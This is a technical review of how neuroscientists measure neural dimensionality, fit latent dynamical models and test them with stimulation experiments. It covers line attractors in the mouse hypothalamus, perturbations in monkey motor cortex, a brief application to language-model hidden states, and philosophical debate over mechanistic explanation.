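Researchers often measure how many dimensions a recording has before they choose the size of a model. A common measure is the participation ratio. The analyst finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance (the principal components) and combines their variances λᵢ:

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If K directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D is K. With unequal variances, D gives more weight to the larger ones. If one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others each have a variance of 1, the variances sum to 20 and their squares sum to 110, so D is 20²/110, or about 3.6, even though eleven directions are active. A researcher who rounded D up and kept four directions would retain 65% of the variance and discard seven active directions, any of which could carry the computation.

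A low D may also reflect the experiment more than the circuit. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, reviewed 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys in which a few dimensions explained much of the variance in recordings of many more neurons. They proved that a simple task limits D when the analyst averages activity over trials, as was usual in such experiments.

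The limit depends on how quickly the population's activity can change. If a reach lasts a time T and the activity takes a time τ to change appreciably, the path can bend into a new direction only about T/τ times. The exact limit for one reach is √(2/π) · T/τ. In one monkey, T was 600 milliseconds and τ was 126 milliseconds, so the average activity during a single reach could have a D of at most 3.8.

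Reaching in different directions adds a second parameter, the angle. If activity changes appreciably only when the angle changes by Δ, the same argument gives a limit of √(2/π) · 2π/Δ across angles. Gao and colleagues call the product of the two limits the neural task complexity, or NTC:

NTC = 4T / (τΔ)

D can't exceed the NTC or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller.

| | Recorded neurons | NTC | Measured D |
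|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Monkey G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

Recording more neurons during the same task would not raise D above the NTC, provided the new neurons' activity varied as smoothly as that of the old ones. Gao and colleagues point out that this would hold even for a recording of all the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex. They tested the prediction in reverse by discarding up to two-thirds of the neurons from monkey H and half from monkey G, looking at single reaches and single moments, and found that D barely changed.

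Finding about seven dimensions in 109 neurons does not by itself show that the circuit confines activity to a small space. Even a random smooth path, with no other structure, would have only 10.5 dimensions, the full NTC. Low dimension indicates an additional constraint from the circuit only if D is far below both the NTC and the number of neurons. That can happen, for example, in a fast network that amplifies a few directions and suppresses the rest.

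Gao and colleagues conclude that motor cortex activity is as high-dimensional as the task and the activity's own smoothness allow. That seems a little strong for monkey G, whose D was only about half the limit, although the values for single reaches and single moments were closer to their limits. The limit also depends partly on the circuit, which helps determine τ and Δ. Because the theory concerns trial averages, it does not limit activity that varies from trial to trial.

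The paper also shows that if the activity is spread randomly across the neurons, the number of neurons needed to keep distances along the path roughly correct grows only with the logarithm of the NTC and of the population's size. Low-dimensional plots from past experiments may therefore have about the right shape, even with a small sample of neurons. This is compatible with the false attractors that Qian and colleagues found, since the wrong flow field can still produce a path of the right shape.

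### Many dimensions from two variables

A high measured dimension can also be misleading. In *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) built a network whose firing rates fill an unlimited number of dimensions, although two latent variables determine all the rates.

They placed the neurons at random angles on a ring and made each connection strength a shifted cosine of the angle between the two neurons. A matrix of such cosines has rank two, so in a very large network two variables describe the summed input to every neuron. With the strength and shift that the researchers chose, the distance r of the latent state from the origin and its angle φ follow

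dr/dt = 1 − r, dφ/dt = 1/r

The state settles onto a circle of radius 1 and goes around it once every 2π time units. This is a limit cycle, so the dynamics are not chaotic.

Each neuron is fully on when its summed input is zero or more and off otherwise, so its firing rate is a square wave. A square wave is a sum of infinitely many sine waves at odd multiples of the basic frequency. Neurons at different angles switch on at different times, so reproducing all their rates as weighted sums of common signals takes two dimensions for each of these frequencies.

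The researchers' formula assigns 81% of the variance to the first pair, 9% to the second and 3% to the third. Explaining 95% of the variance takes nine dimensions, and 99% takes 41. The participation ratio is exactly 3. The path is a closed loop, which is one-dimensional. Two latent variables generate the activity, and none of these measures gives that number, although all of them correctly describe the network.

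An essay in The Transmitter illustrates the difference with a printed page folded into a paper crane. Principal component analysis finds the three dimensions of the crane, but reading the text requires a nonlinear method that recovers the flat page.

The variances alone can't settle how many latent variables there are. Schmutz and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that if d latent variables are spread evenly over a sphere and reach the neurons through random weights, the nth largest variance falls off as 1/n^α, with

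α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

Here p describes the neurons' response. It is 0 if they switch on abruptly and 1 if their rate rises in a straight line above a threshold. Earlier recordings of spontaneous activity in mouse visual cortex gave an α of about 1.14. By this formula, that could mean about 8 latent variables if p is 0 or about 22 if p is 1.

To estimate the number from data, the researchers recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex. They trained a network to compress the activity of 500 neurons into a few latent variables and use those variables to predict the activity of 1,000 other neurons. Each predicted rate was a weighted sum of the latent variables passed through a simple nonlinear function. The table gives the average number of latent variables needed to reach 95% of the best score, with a fully linear model for comparison.

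| Condition | Nonlinear response | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The gratings most clearly support the idea that a few latent variables can produce high-dimensional activity. They differ only in direction, and the inferred latent variables resembled the sine and cosine of the angle. Without a stimulus, the linear model needed almost as few variables as the nonlinear one, so the neurons' nonlinearity made little difference to the count. The 95% threshold also leaves out the small variances that make the activity high-dimensional. For natural images, the linear model's lower count is an underestimate because the model explained less of the activity.

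Schmutz and colleagues caution that a low-dimensional model of the responses to natural images might still exist, since each session yielded only a few thousand training examples. Their method also estimates the latent state at each moment but doesn't model how it changes, so it doesn't test whether a rule with seven variables could generate the next state. During spontaneous activity, the latent variables were related to the mouse's running speed, so some of what looks like internal dynamics may reflect movement or arousal.

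Large, chaotic networks with random connections produce a different kind of high-dimensional activity. As the network grows, the correlations between its neurons shrink toward zero, so a few latent variables can't account for most of the activity. But brains may not be wired this way. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024) note that maps of real circuits show much more structure than independent random connections, and they developed a theory of how that structure shapes activity. If a circuit needs many latent variables, a modeler can add them, but *Building population models for large-scale neural recordings* (2021) warns that the model may no longer be easy to interpret.

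### Forecasts of chaotic activity

Even the correct model of a chaotic system will fail at long forecasts. In the Lorenz system, a small error grows by a factor of about e^(0.9t) in time t. An error of 0.001 in the starting state therefore reaches 1 after ln(1,000)/0.9, or about 7.7 time units. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 2.6 time units.

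After that, the forecast and the real path are like two unrelated samples from the same system. If the activity has variance σ², the expected squared error between two such samples is 2σ², which gives an R² of −1. A model that always predicts the average has an error of σ² and an R² of 0, so it would score higher than the true equations on long-range forecasts.

Short forecasts have the opposite problem, because a wrong model can do well on them. *Reconstructing Computational Dynamics from Neural Measurements with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Durstewitz, Koppe and Thurm, 2023) gives the example of a model with a limit cycle at the main frequencies of a chaotic system. Its squared error can be fairly low, even though the true system has no limit cycle.

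Training can also bias a model against chaos. Common methods adjust the parameters by calculating how an early change would affect later errors. If small changes grow exponentially at a rate of 0.9 per time unit, they become about 66 million times larger after 20 time units, which makes training unstable. Some network designs prevent this growth, but Durstewitz and colleagues warn that the same constraints can make chaos or multiple stable states mathematically impossible. A researcher might then find a single stable state in the fitted model because the design allowed nothing else. Researchers can instead pull the model back toward the data at intervals during training, then let it run freely for the test.

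### Comparing long-run behavior

Durstewitz and colleagues recommend judging a reconstruction by properties that don't depend on the exact starting state. The researcher runs the fitted model for a long time without further data, then compares its activity with the recording in several ways.

- The state distribution shows which states the system visits and how often. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.
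- The power spectrum shows how much of the activity's variance occurs at each frequency.
- The Lyapunov exponents are the long-run rates at which small displacements grow or shrink. A positive one means that nearby paths separate exponentially, as in chaos.

Each of these can miss an error that another detects. A model that goes around the right circle twice as fast as the real system has the right state distribution but the wrong spectrum. A damped oscillation sustained by noise can have a spectrum much like that of a limit cycle, but its states cluster around a fixed point instead of forming a ring.

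These tests suit long recordings made under steady conditions, but in many experiments each trial lasts about a second and the input keeps changing. Durstewitz and colleagues trained a network on recordings of prefrontal neurons in rodents learning a changed rule, then ran it for longer than a typical trial. The network's activity never reached an attractor during the trial, but later converged to a chaotic one. They suggest that the transient activity, rather than the attractor, may perform the computation. This is a good reason not to explain a trial by a fixed point that the activity never reaches. It is much weaker evidence that the rodents' brains contain a chaotic attractor, because the chaos appeared only after the recorded part of the trial.

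### Accurate velocities, wrong attractor

A model can also predict every small step well and still get the long-run behavior wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, fitted neural differential equations to 10,000 points on a path of the Lorenz system. One model had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. But when it ran freely from a random starting state, it produced a path unlike almost any path of the real system.

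The researchers then trained the same types of network to match both the values of the true rule and its slopes, which form the Jacobian. The table compares free runs of 500 time units and the Lyapunov exponents.

| Network | Trained to match | Distance between state distributions | Error in Lyapunov exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | values | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
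| Fully connected | values and slopes | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Residual | values | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | values and slopes | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | values | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier | values and slopes | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Adding 0.01 · sin(1,000z) to a flow field changes the velocity by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 10, which is enough to turn a stable point into an unstable one.

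The residual network shows why one long-run test may not be enough. When trained on values alone, it reproduced the state distribution and average fairly accurately, but its Lyapunov exponents were about as wrong as the fully connected network's. The models trained this way got the positive exponent, about 0.9, roughly right. The large error was in the negative exponent, which should be about −14.5. This means the models had the wrong decay rate for displacements off the attractor, which decay in the true system with a time constant of about 0.07 time units. A researcher who checked only the largest exponent, as many do, would have missed the error.

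Including data from paths that had not yet reached the attractor did not solve the problem, so unvisited regions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues explain the success of slope matching by shadowing. In an idealized class of chaotic systems, if a model's values and slopes are both close enough to the true ones everywhere, then every true path has a model path that starts from a slightly different state and stays near it forever. That model path may not be typical of the model, so the theory needs further conditions to explain the accurate statistics.

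The remedy is hard to apply to a brain because Park and colleagues calculated the slopes from the Lorenz equations, and we don't know the equations for a brain. The residual analysis by Galgali and colleagues can provide some information about the slopes, but only under the conditions described earlier.

### A switching model of a language model's hidden states

Researchers have begun to fit similar models to language models. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer activity of eight language models at the end of each sentence of their written reasoning, which gave about 40,000 transitions between sentences. They fitted a switching linear system with four regimes to the 40 largest components, which captured only about half the variance. On held-out data, the model predicted the next state with an R² of 0.68 in one report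 and 0.74 in another, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule. Simulated paths also reproduced the sizes of the steps and their correlations over time. They suggest that the regimes are phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or getting stuck in a loop, but the fit doesn't establish this. The next sentence depends on all the preceding text, not just on the final-layer state at the last sentence boundary, so the fitted system lacks variables that the language model uses. In a further test, they inserted misinformation into the prompts, and a three-regime version predicted with 88% accuracy whether one language model would end up endorsing it. This test changed the input, and in the main experiments they did not alter the hidden state directly to see whether it would then evolve as the fitted regimes predict.

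## Perturbation as a test of the fitted dynamics

An experimenter who changes a system's state directly can answer questions that recordings of its normal activity can't. The altered flip-flop flow from earlier has only one stable state, but it matches the true flow wherever z is above 0.5, so no amount of recording in that range can distinguish the two. A single push from z = +1 to −0.5 can distinguish them. The true flow there is −0.375, so the state continues to −1 and stays. The altered flow is +0.625, so the state returns to +1.

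Stimulation also helps with unmeasured inputs. If the experimenter stimulates on randomly chosen trials and subtracts the average unstimulated path from the average stimulated one, any input with the same average in both sets cancels. If the stimulation is weak, the remaining difference grows or shrinks according to the internal dynamics, as in the residual analysis by Galgali and colleagues. In that analysis, an input that varied from trial to trial could be mistaken for memory. Random stimulation removes this problem because the animal's attention can't depend on which trials the experimenter picks. It doesn't remove feedback, so if the stimulated neurons excite another brain area that sends signals back, the difference includes the response of the whole loop.

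### Pushing the two integrators

Fitted models made both integrators simulated by Qian and colleagues look like line attractors, but the circuits respond very differently to a push. In the circuit that is a line attractor, a push of size a along a pattern with eigenvalue λ decays to a·e^(−(1−λ)t/τ) after time t. One pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.999, so 95% of a push along it remains after 50τ. The other patterns have eigenvalues of 0.2, so a push along one of them decays to 2% after 5τ, and the state returns to its starting point on the line.

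In the simplest chain, each pattern follows τ dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + xₖ₋₁. A push of size a into one pattern reaches the pattern m steps later as

a · (t/τ)^m · e^(−t/τ) / m!

These are Poisson probabilities with mean t/τ. The total activity left in the chain is therefore a times the probability that a Poisson count with this mean is no larger than the number of patterns still ahead. This total stays close to a until the signal nears the end of the chain, then falls to zero.

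| Where the push enters | Left after 5τ | After 10τ | After 50τ | After 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line attractor, along the line | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Chain, 99 patterns ahead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Chain, 9 patterns ahead | 97% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain, last pattern | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A long-lasting response is not enough to identify a line attractor, so the experimenter also has to vary the direction in which the activity is pushed. In the chain that Qian and colleagues simulated, every activity pattern also feeds the last one, which carries the running total and dominates the recorded activity. The effect of a push along this dominant direction fades in about τ. A push into the first pattern, which accounts for little of the recorded activity, displaces the last pattern for hundreds of τ. In a symmetric line attractor, by contrast, the push along the dominant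 direction has the lasting effect.

If the connections of a line attractor aren't symmetric, some pushes off the line can also change the stored value. A push changes this value only through its component along a direction called the selection vector. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* used this to predict that a random push should barely move the state along the line, because it would probably be almost perpendicular to the selection vector.

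The leaky population from earlier, which a steady input holds in place, also returns to its starting point after any push. So if activity returns to the line after being pushed off it, that doesn't show that the population can hold a value by itself.

### An aggressive state in the hypothalamus

The most direct test of a fitted line attractor comes from the hypothalamus, a deep brain region that controls innate behaviors. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed calcium recordings from the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus in male mice that met intruders. Stimulating the neurons there can make a mouse attack, but few of them are active specifically during attacks, so the researchers looked for a signal in the whole population.

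Nair and colleagues fitted a recurrent switching linear system to the neural activity of each of six mice, using the fewest latent variables (seven or eight) and regimes (three or four) that captured 90% of the variance. In the regime where attacks were most likely, one latent variable had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, much longer than the rest. About 20% of the neurons contributed to it. On a normalized scale, its average value was 0.30 while the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. The flow field contained a trough of slow points, which they interpreted as an approximate line attractor that stores the intensity of an aggressive state.

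Some of their evidence went beyond how well the model fit the data. The same method found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus, so it doesn't find one in every dataset. Mice whose fitted models had longer time constants also spent more of their time attacking, with an r² of 0.77 across 14 animals. When the experimenters replaced one intruder with another, activity jumped out of the trough and then returned to nearly the same point.

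But a new intruder also brings new sights and smells, which the model represented only by the distance between the animals and the angle the resident faced. The time constant is uncertain too, because encounters between males lasted about five minutes on average, only a few times longer than the estimated decay. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons and that other brain regions might contribute to the persistence.

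### Stimulating five cells at a time

Two-photon microscopes can stimulate chosen cells with light while recording their neighbors, but the mouse's head has to stay fixed, so it can't fight. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) therefore let head-fixed mice watch other mice fight. Separate recordings from freely moving mice suggested that this was a reasonable substitute, since about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow variable were the same during watching and fighting.

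The researchers fitted a switching model with two latent variables, one slow and one fast, to neural activity recorded while the animal watched mice fight. They ranked the neurons by their readout weights on each variable and chose five high-ranking neurons that responded reliably to light. Then they removed the fighting mice and stimulated the five neurons together in darkness, in two-second bursts 20 seconds apart.

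In eight mice, stimulating five slow cells raised the slow variable. It decayed gradually and had not returned to baseline by the next burst, so the peaks grew until the third burst, after which they stopped growing. In seven mice, the effect of stimulating five fast cells faded to baseline between bursts. When the researchers stimulated the slow cells to move the state along the line and then stimulated the fast cells, the state returned to its new position, not to the original baseline.

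Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated cells one at a time. Stimulating a single slow cell raised the activity of other slow cells, including those more than 50 micrometers away, where stray light was unlikely to reach. In about 36% of the pairs of slow cells, the influence was stronger than the strongest influence of a slow cell on a fast cell. Across eight mice, the strength of the coupling between slow cells correlated with the time constant fitted to activity during watching (r² = 0.87). It had almost no relationship to how quickly the activity ramped up during watching, and Vinograd and colleagues suggest that external input may drive the ramp. If so, the population holds the signal but does not generate all of its time course.

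### Which explanations remain

These results are hard to reconcile with a population that only relays a slow signal from elsewhere. The fight was over, so in a relay the effect of each burst should have faded quickly. A slow calcium indicator is also unlikely to explain them, because stimulating the fast cells produced no buildup and spontaneous calcium signals decayed at similar rates in the two groups.

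The growing peaks are weaker evidence about how the population holds the signal. Suppose each burst adds 1 to the slow variable, which then decays with time constant T. The first three peaks are 1, 1.82 and 2.49 if T is 100 seconds, and 1, 1.37 and 1.50 if T is 20 seconds. Synapses whose effects last 20 seconds would produce the smaller buildup without any loop.

Such slow synapses are part of the mechanism that Vinograd and colleagues favor. In their model of 1,000 spiking neurons, the network's time constant is τₛ/(1 − λ), where τₛ is the synaptic time constant and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix. They needed network time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds. With 0.1-second synapses, λ would have to lie between 0.998 and 0.9995, which requires very precise tuning. With 20-second synapses, λ only has to lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

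Slow synapses make the memory more robust, but they also make a chain more plausible. A chain of five patterns, each lasting 20 seconds, could hold a signal for about 100 seconds. Vinograd and colleagues' fitted model had only two latent variables, so it couldn't represent such a chain. Stimulating five cells would probably activate several patterns of a distributed chain at once, so a lasting response doesn't rule out a chain. A more decisive experiment would compare the responses to stimulating different groups of slow cells. In a line attractor, the groups may move the state by different amounts, but the later decay should have the same time constant. In a chain, the response's duration should depend on which group is stimulated.

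The loop could also pass through another brain area. In the premotor cortex of mice, for example, planning activity recovers after experimenters briefly silence one hemisphere, but its selectivity doesn't recover after they silence both. The stimulation in the hypothalamus left all other areas intact, so it can't show that the local connections are sufficient.

The evidence for a link to aggression is still mostly correlational. Stimulating the five cells caused no overt change in behavior, although the mouse was head-fixed and had no opponent, so it had little opportunity to show one. Even a persistent change in behavior wouldn't have shown where the memory is held. In *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, stimulating one group of neurons left female flies in an aggressive state for minutes, but imaging showed no persistent activity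 in those neurons. The persistent activity that Vinograd and colleagues recorded in the hypothalamus is better evidence about where the signal is present.

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, tested a similar model in freely behaving female mice. They briefly inhibited the same region when activity was at different positions along the fitted line, and each time activity returned to the nearest fixed point. The model predicted this recovery even though it was fitted without the stimulation periods or the 20 seconds after each one. This is good evidence for the flow around the line, but it is less informative about the flow along the line, because a population held in place by steady input would also return.

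### A wrong prediction in motor cortex

A model that fitted normal activity in motor cortex incorrectly predicted how the area would respond to a perturbation. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) tested three accounts of how motor cortex controls reaching. If it is a reservoir, with rich dynamics in many directions, almost any perturbation should cause a long, complex response. If outside signals guide its activity along a set path, the response to any perturbation should fade quickly. If only a few directions govern its dynamics, the response should last only when the perturbation reaches those directions.

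The researchers used light to excite neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys for 200 milliseconds at various points in a reaching task. The light displaced the population's state by more than the largest distance between any two states in unstimulated trials. Much of the displacement was along directions in which activity also varied during normal reaching. The effect still decayed rapidly once the light went off, and the monkeys' reaches did not change, except that they started slightly later when the light hit premotor cortex at the go signal.

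A linear dynamical system fitted to unstimulated trials predicted a slow recovery from stimulation. When the researchers added the stimulated trials to the fit, the same kind of model reproduced both the slow activity during reaching and the fast recovery. A linear model was therefore flexible enough, but the unstimulated trials hadn't determined the flow in the direction in which stimulation pushed the activity.

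A system with two variables shows how this can happen:

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 10z₂, dz₂/dt = −0.1z₂

After a brief initial period, z₁ is about 11 times as large as z₂, and both decay with a time constant of 10. But z₁ decays this slowly only because z₂ drives it. Almost all the recorded variance is in z₁, so a model with one latent variable would treat z₁ as a slow variable. If an experimenter pushes z₁ alone, 5% of the push remains after three time units, whereas the one-variable model predicts 74%. The direction with the most activity is different from the direction that controls future activity, as is typical of non-normal dynamics.

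Electrical stimulation affected the neurons for longer than light did and sometimes altered the reaches. It changed movement only to the extent that it changed activity in the few directions that governed the task dynamics. O'Shea and colleagues therefore favor low-dimensional dynamics embedded in a larger network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, similar to the low-rank networks described earlier. Their fitted model of such a network predicted the time course of recovery from both light and electrical stimulation. The fast recovery from light is strong evidence against a reservoir. The evidence against externally guided activity is somewhat weaker, because electrical stimulation could also have reached other areas and changed the signals they sent back.

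### Building in cell types and connections

Researchers can also try to improve a model's predictions by restricting its connections before fitting it. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* simulated two circuits, each with two areas of 250 spiking neurons. Area A drove area B in both circuits, but B sent signals back to A in only one. The two areas in each circuit were always active or quiet together, and the circuits had nearly identical average activity, so recordings gave little indication of whether the feedback existed.

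They fitted generic recurrent networks and biologically constrained ones to 1,000 trials from each circuit, then stimulated area B in the models without refitting them. The constrained models had spiking neurons and sparse connections between areas. Each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory (Dale's law), and the inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. The table gives the distance between each model's activity and the true circuit's, so lower is better.

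| Model | No feedback, unstimulated | No feedback, stimulated | Feedback, unstimulated | Feedback, stimulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| All constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| With long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The generic models fitted normal activity slightly better than the constrained models but predicted the effects of stimulation much worse. Their average error for the change in the proportion of active trials was 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained models. Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement, while spiking made no clear difference.

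These two constraints probably mattered because the experimenters silence an area by exciting its inhibitory neurons with light. If a model allows those neurons to excite their targets, or to inhibit a distant area directly, its first response to the light is wrong. The constraints correct that first response, but they don't guarantee that the model's longer-term dynamics are right.

The improvement was smaller in real mice. The researchers fitted networks of 1,500 neurons to recordings from six cortical areas during a task in which mice licked after a whisker touch. They then predicted how silencing each area would change the probability of licking. The average error was 21 percentage points for the generic models and 16 for the constrained ones. The constrained model underestimated the effect of silencing three of the areas. The silenced trials provided only behavioral data, so a model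 could predict the right change in licking with the wrong neural response.

In an artificial network, researchers can also change the connections themselves. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fitted a small circuit to networks trained on a decision task in which the relevant sensory feature depends on context. The circuit's latent variables represent parts of the task and influence one another through recurrent connections. In the fitted circuit, the representation of the context inhibited responses to the irrelevant feature. When the researchers altered patterns of connections in the trained networks, behavior changed as the latent circuit predicted.

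Changing a circuit's connections tests a claim about the circuit more directly than perturbing its activity does. A change to one connection in a latent circuit corresponds to a pattern of small changes to connections across the full network. If the readout C has perpendicular columns of unit length, adding δ · Cₖᵢ · Cₗⱼ to the connection from each neuron l to each neuron k strengthens the link from latent variable j to latent variable i by δ. No current method can make such a change in a living brain, so experimenters usually have to perturb activity instead.

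### Fitting a model to interventions

The motor cortex study suggests including perturbations in the fit from the beginning. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, prove what this can determine under strong assumptions. Their latent state follows

z(t+1) = m ⊙ f(z(t)) + Bu(t) + noise

Here f gives the next state instead of a velocity, u is the known stimulation, B determines which latent variables the stimulation reaches, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The mask m is 0 for the latent variables that the stimulation reaches and 1 for the others. The new value of a stimulated variable therefore depends only on the stimulation and noise, not on the previous state. Tolle and colleagues call this a hard intervention.

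The first step of the proof assumes that the readout is smooth and one-to-one, that f is smooth and has an invertible Jacobian at some point, and that the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance everywhere. Under these assumptions, ideal data determine the latent state up to a linear transformation and a shift. This rules out bending the axes but still allows the shears described earlier, such as replacing z₁ with z₁ + z₂.

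Hard interventions can rule out the shears. When stimulation reaches only z₁, the next value of z₁ no longer depends on the past. The sum z₁ + z₂ still does, because z₂ still follows its own dynamics. The sum therefore can't be the stimulated variable, and a model that treats it as one can be rejected. If for every pair of latent variables some stimulation reaches one but not the other, only the variables' order, scales and zero points remain undetermined. Two stimulations can be enough for four variables, if one reaches the first and second and the other reaches the first and third.

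The theorem also assumes that activity can reach every part of the latent space, both with and without stimulation. Tolle and colleagues point out that in practice, the dynamics are identified only where the training paths go. Interventions let an experimenter send activity into unvisited regions, but the dynamics remain unidentified wherever activity still doesn't go.

In simulations, the researchers fitted the model to a stable point, a line attractor and a system with two stable states, all of which can produce similar paths in decision tasks. A linear version recovered the first two but merged the two stable states into one, while the nonlinear version recovered all three flow fields. For the system with two stable states, the accuracy of the latent paths rose from near chance without stimulation to near the maximum with about 600 pulses. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more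 than making their timing irregular. The model reconstructed the recorded activity almost perfectly even when its latent paths were wrong, whereas the accuracy of its forecasts from the starting state alone closely tracked the accuracy of the latent paths.

The human test used electrical recordings from 99 channels inside the brain of one patient with epilepsy, across 50 stimulation sites and 423 trials. The researchers withheld one site from training and used its position to estimate how stimulation there would enter the model. The correlation between forecast and recorded activity was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one.

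This forecast is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model found the true dynamics. The withheld site was only 3.5 millimeters from a site used in training, so a model could do well by predicting much the same response at both. Tolle and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover unseen sites. It's also unclear how closely an electrical pulse resembles a hard intervention, since a pulse may add to ongoing activity without erasing its dependence on the past. In their simulations, the method tolerated some departure from hard interventions.

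### From a latent push to real neurons

A strong push can move activity to states for which the model has no data. In the motor cortex experiment, the light displaced activity by more than the full range seen during normal reaching. If a prediction fails in such states, the flow field may still be accurate near the usual paths. Weaker pushes avoid this problem but are harder to detect. If the noise stays the same, a push half as large takes four times as many trials to measure with the same relative precision.

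Stimulation can produce an abnormal population state even when each stimulated cell's activity is normal. Vinograd and colleagues found that the stimulated slow cells were about as active as they had been while the mouse watched a fight. But five active cells among inactive neighbors may form a pattern that never occurs naturally.

A change in the latent variable also doesn't determine which neurons to stimulate, because many patterns of stimulation produce the same change. The choice of pattern matters in the three low-rank networks from earlier. Each has 100 neurons, and the latent variable is their average activity. Raising every neuron's activity by 1 raises this average by 1, and so does raising the activity of either half of the neurons by 2. The table shows the part of the change that decays slowly, with a time constant of 10. The rest disappears in about one time unit.

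| Network | Raise all by 1 | Raise neurons 1–50 by 2 | Raise neurons 51–100 by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform excitation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the neurons send nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Excitation and inhibition | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A latent model fitted to normal activity would predict a lasting change of 1 in every case. The differences come from the neurons' outgoing connections, which the readout doesn't contain. Vinograd and colleagues chose cells by their readout weights, which describe how strongly each cell reflects the slow variable, not how strongly it drives that variable. Their result is informative because stimulating these cells did move the slow variable. If it hadn't, it would have been hard to tell whether the line attractor was absent or the researchers had stimulated the wrong cells.

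## When a well-fitting model counts as an explanation

A researcher could know a population's flow field exactly and still not know which neurons to stimulate, or what would happen if half of them stopped firing. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a model that gives only the flow field explains anything. One example they often discuss is a one-variable equation for how people move their fingers, which doesn't model neurons.

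### Two fingers and one equation

People who move both index fingers rhythmically can keep them in step or half a cycle apart. If they start half a cycle apart and speed up, at some point they switch to moving in step. In 1985, Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this using the relative phase φ, which is 0 when the fingers are in step and π when they are half a cycle apart:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

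Both a and b are positive, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The slope of the flow at φ = π is a − 4b, so the half-cycle pattern is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. If a is 1, a small disturbance decays with a time constant of 0.33 when b is 1 and 5 when b is 0.3, and it grows when b is below 0.25. People should therefore recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach the switch. The slope at φ = 0 is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so people who have switched should stay in step when they slow down again. Lamb and Chemero (2014) report in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science* that both effects occur in experiments.

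*Movement Coordination* (2009) describes the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model as probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement. Researchers have extended it to coordination between an arm and a leg, and between the limbs of two people. But the equation has no terms for muscles, nerves or brain areas.

### What mechanists require

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. Otherwise, the model just redescribes the phenomenon. Under the full requirement, which Ross (2015) quotes in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, the model's variables must correspond to components of the mechanism or to their activities, properties or organization, and the dependencies among the variables must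 correspond to causal relations among the components.

On this view, the finger equation predicts the switch but doesn't explain it, because relative phase is a feature of the behavior rather than part of what produces it. Craver makes a similar point in *When mechanistic models explain* about Ptolemy's models, which traced the planets' paths through the night sky but didn't explain them.

A model can meet the requirement without representing every component. Ross quotes Kaplan as saying that it's enough for at least one variable to correspond to an identifiable component and at least one dependency to correspond to a causal one. Suppose a researcher fits a line attractor to recordings from the feedforward chain. The model's slow variable corresponds to the activity pattern that dominates the recordings. But in the model this pattern sustains itself, whereas in the chain other patterns drive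 it. The model therefore meets the condition on variables but not the one on dependencies, and checking only that the latent variables match real activity would miss the error.

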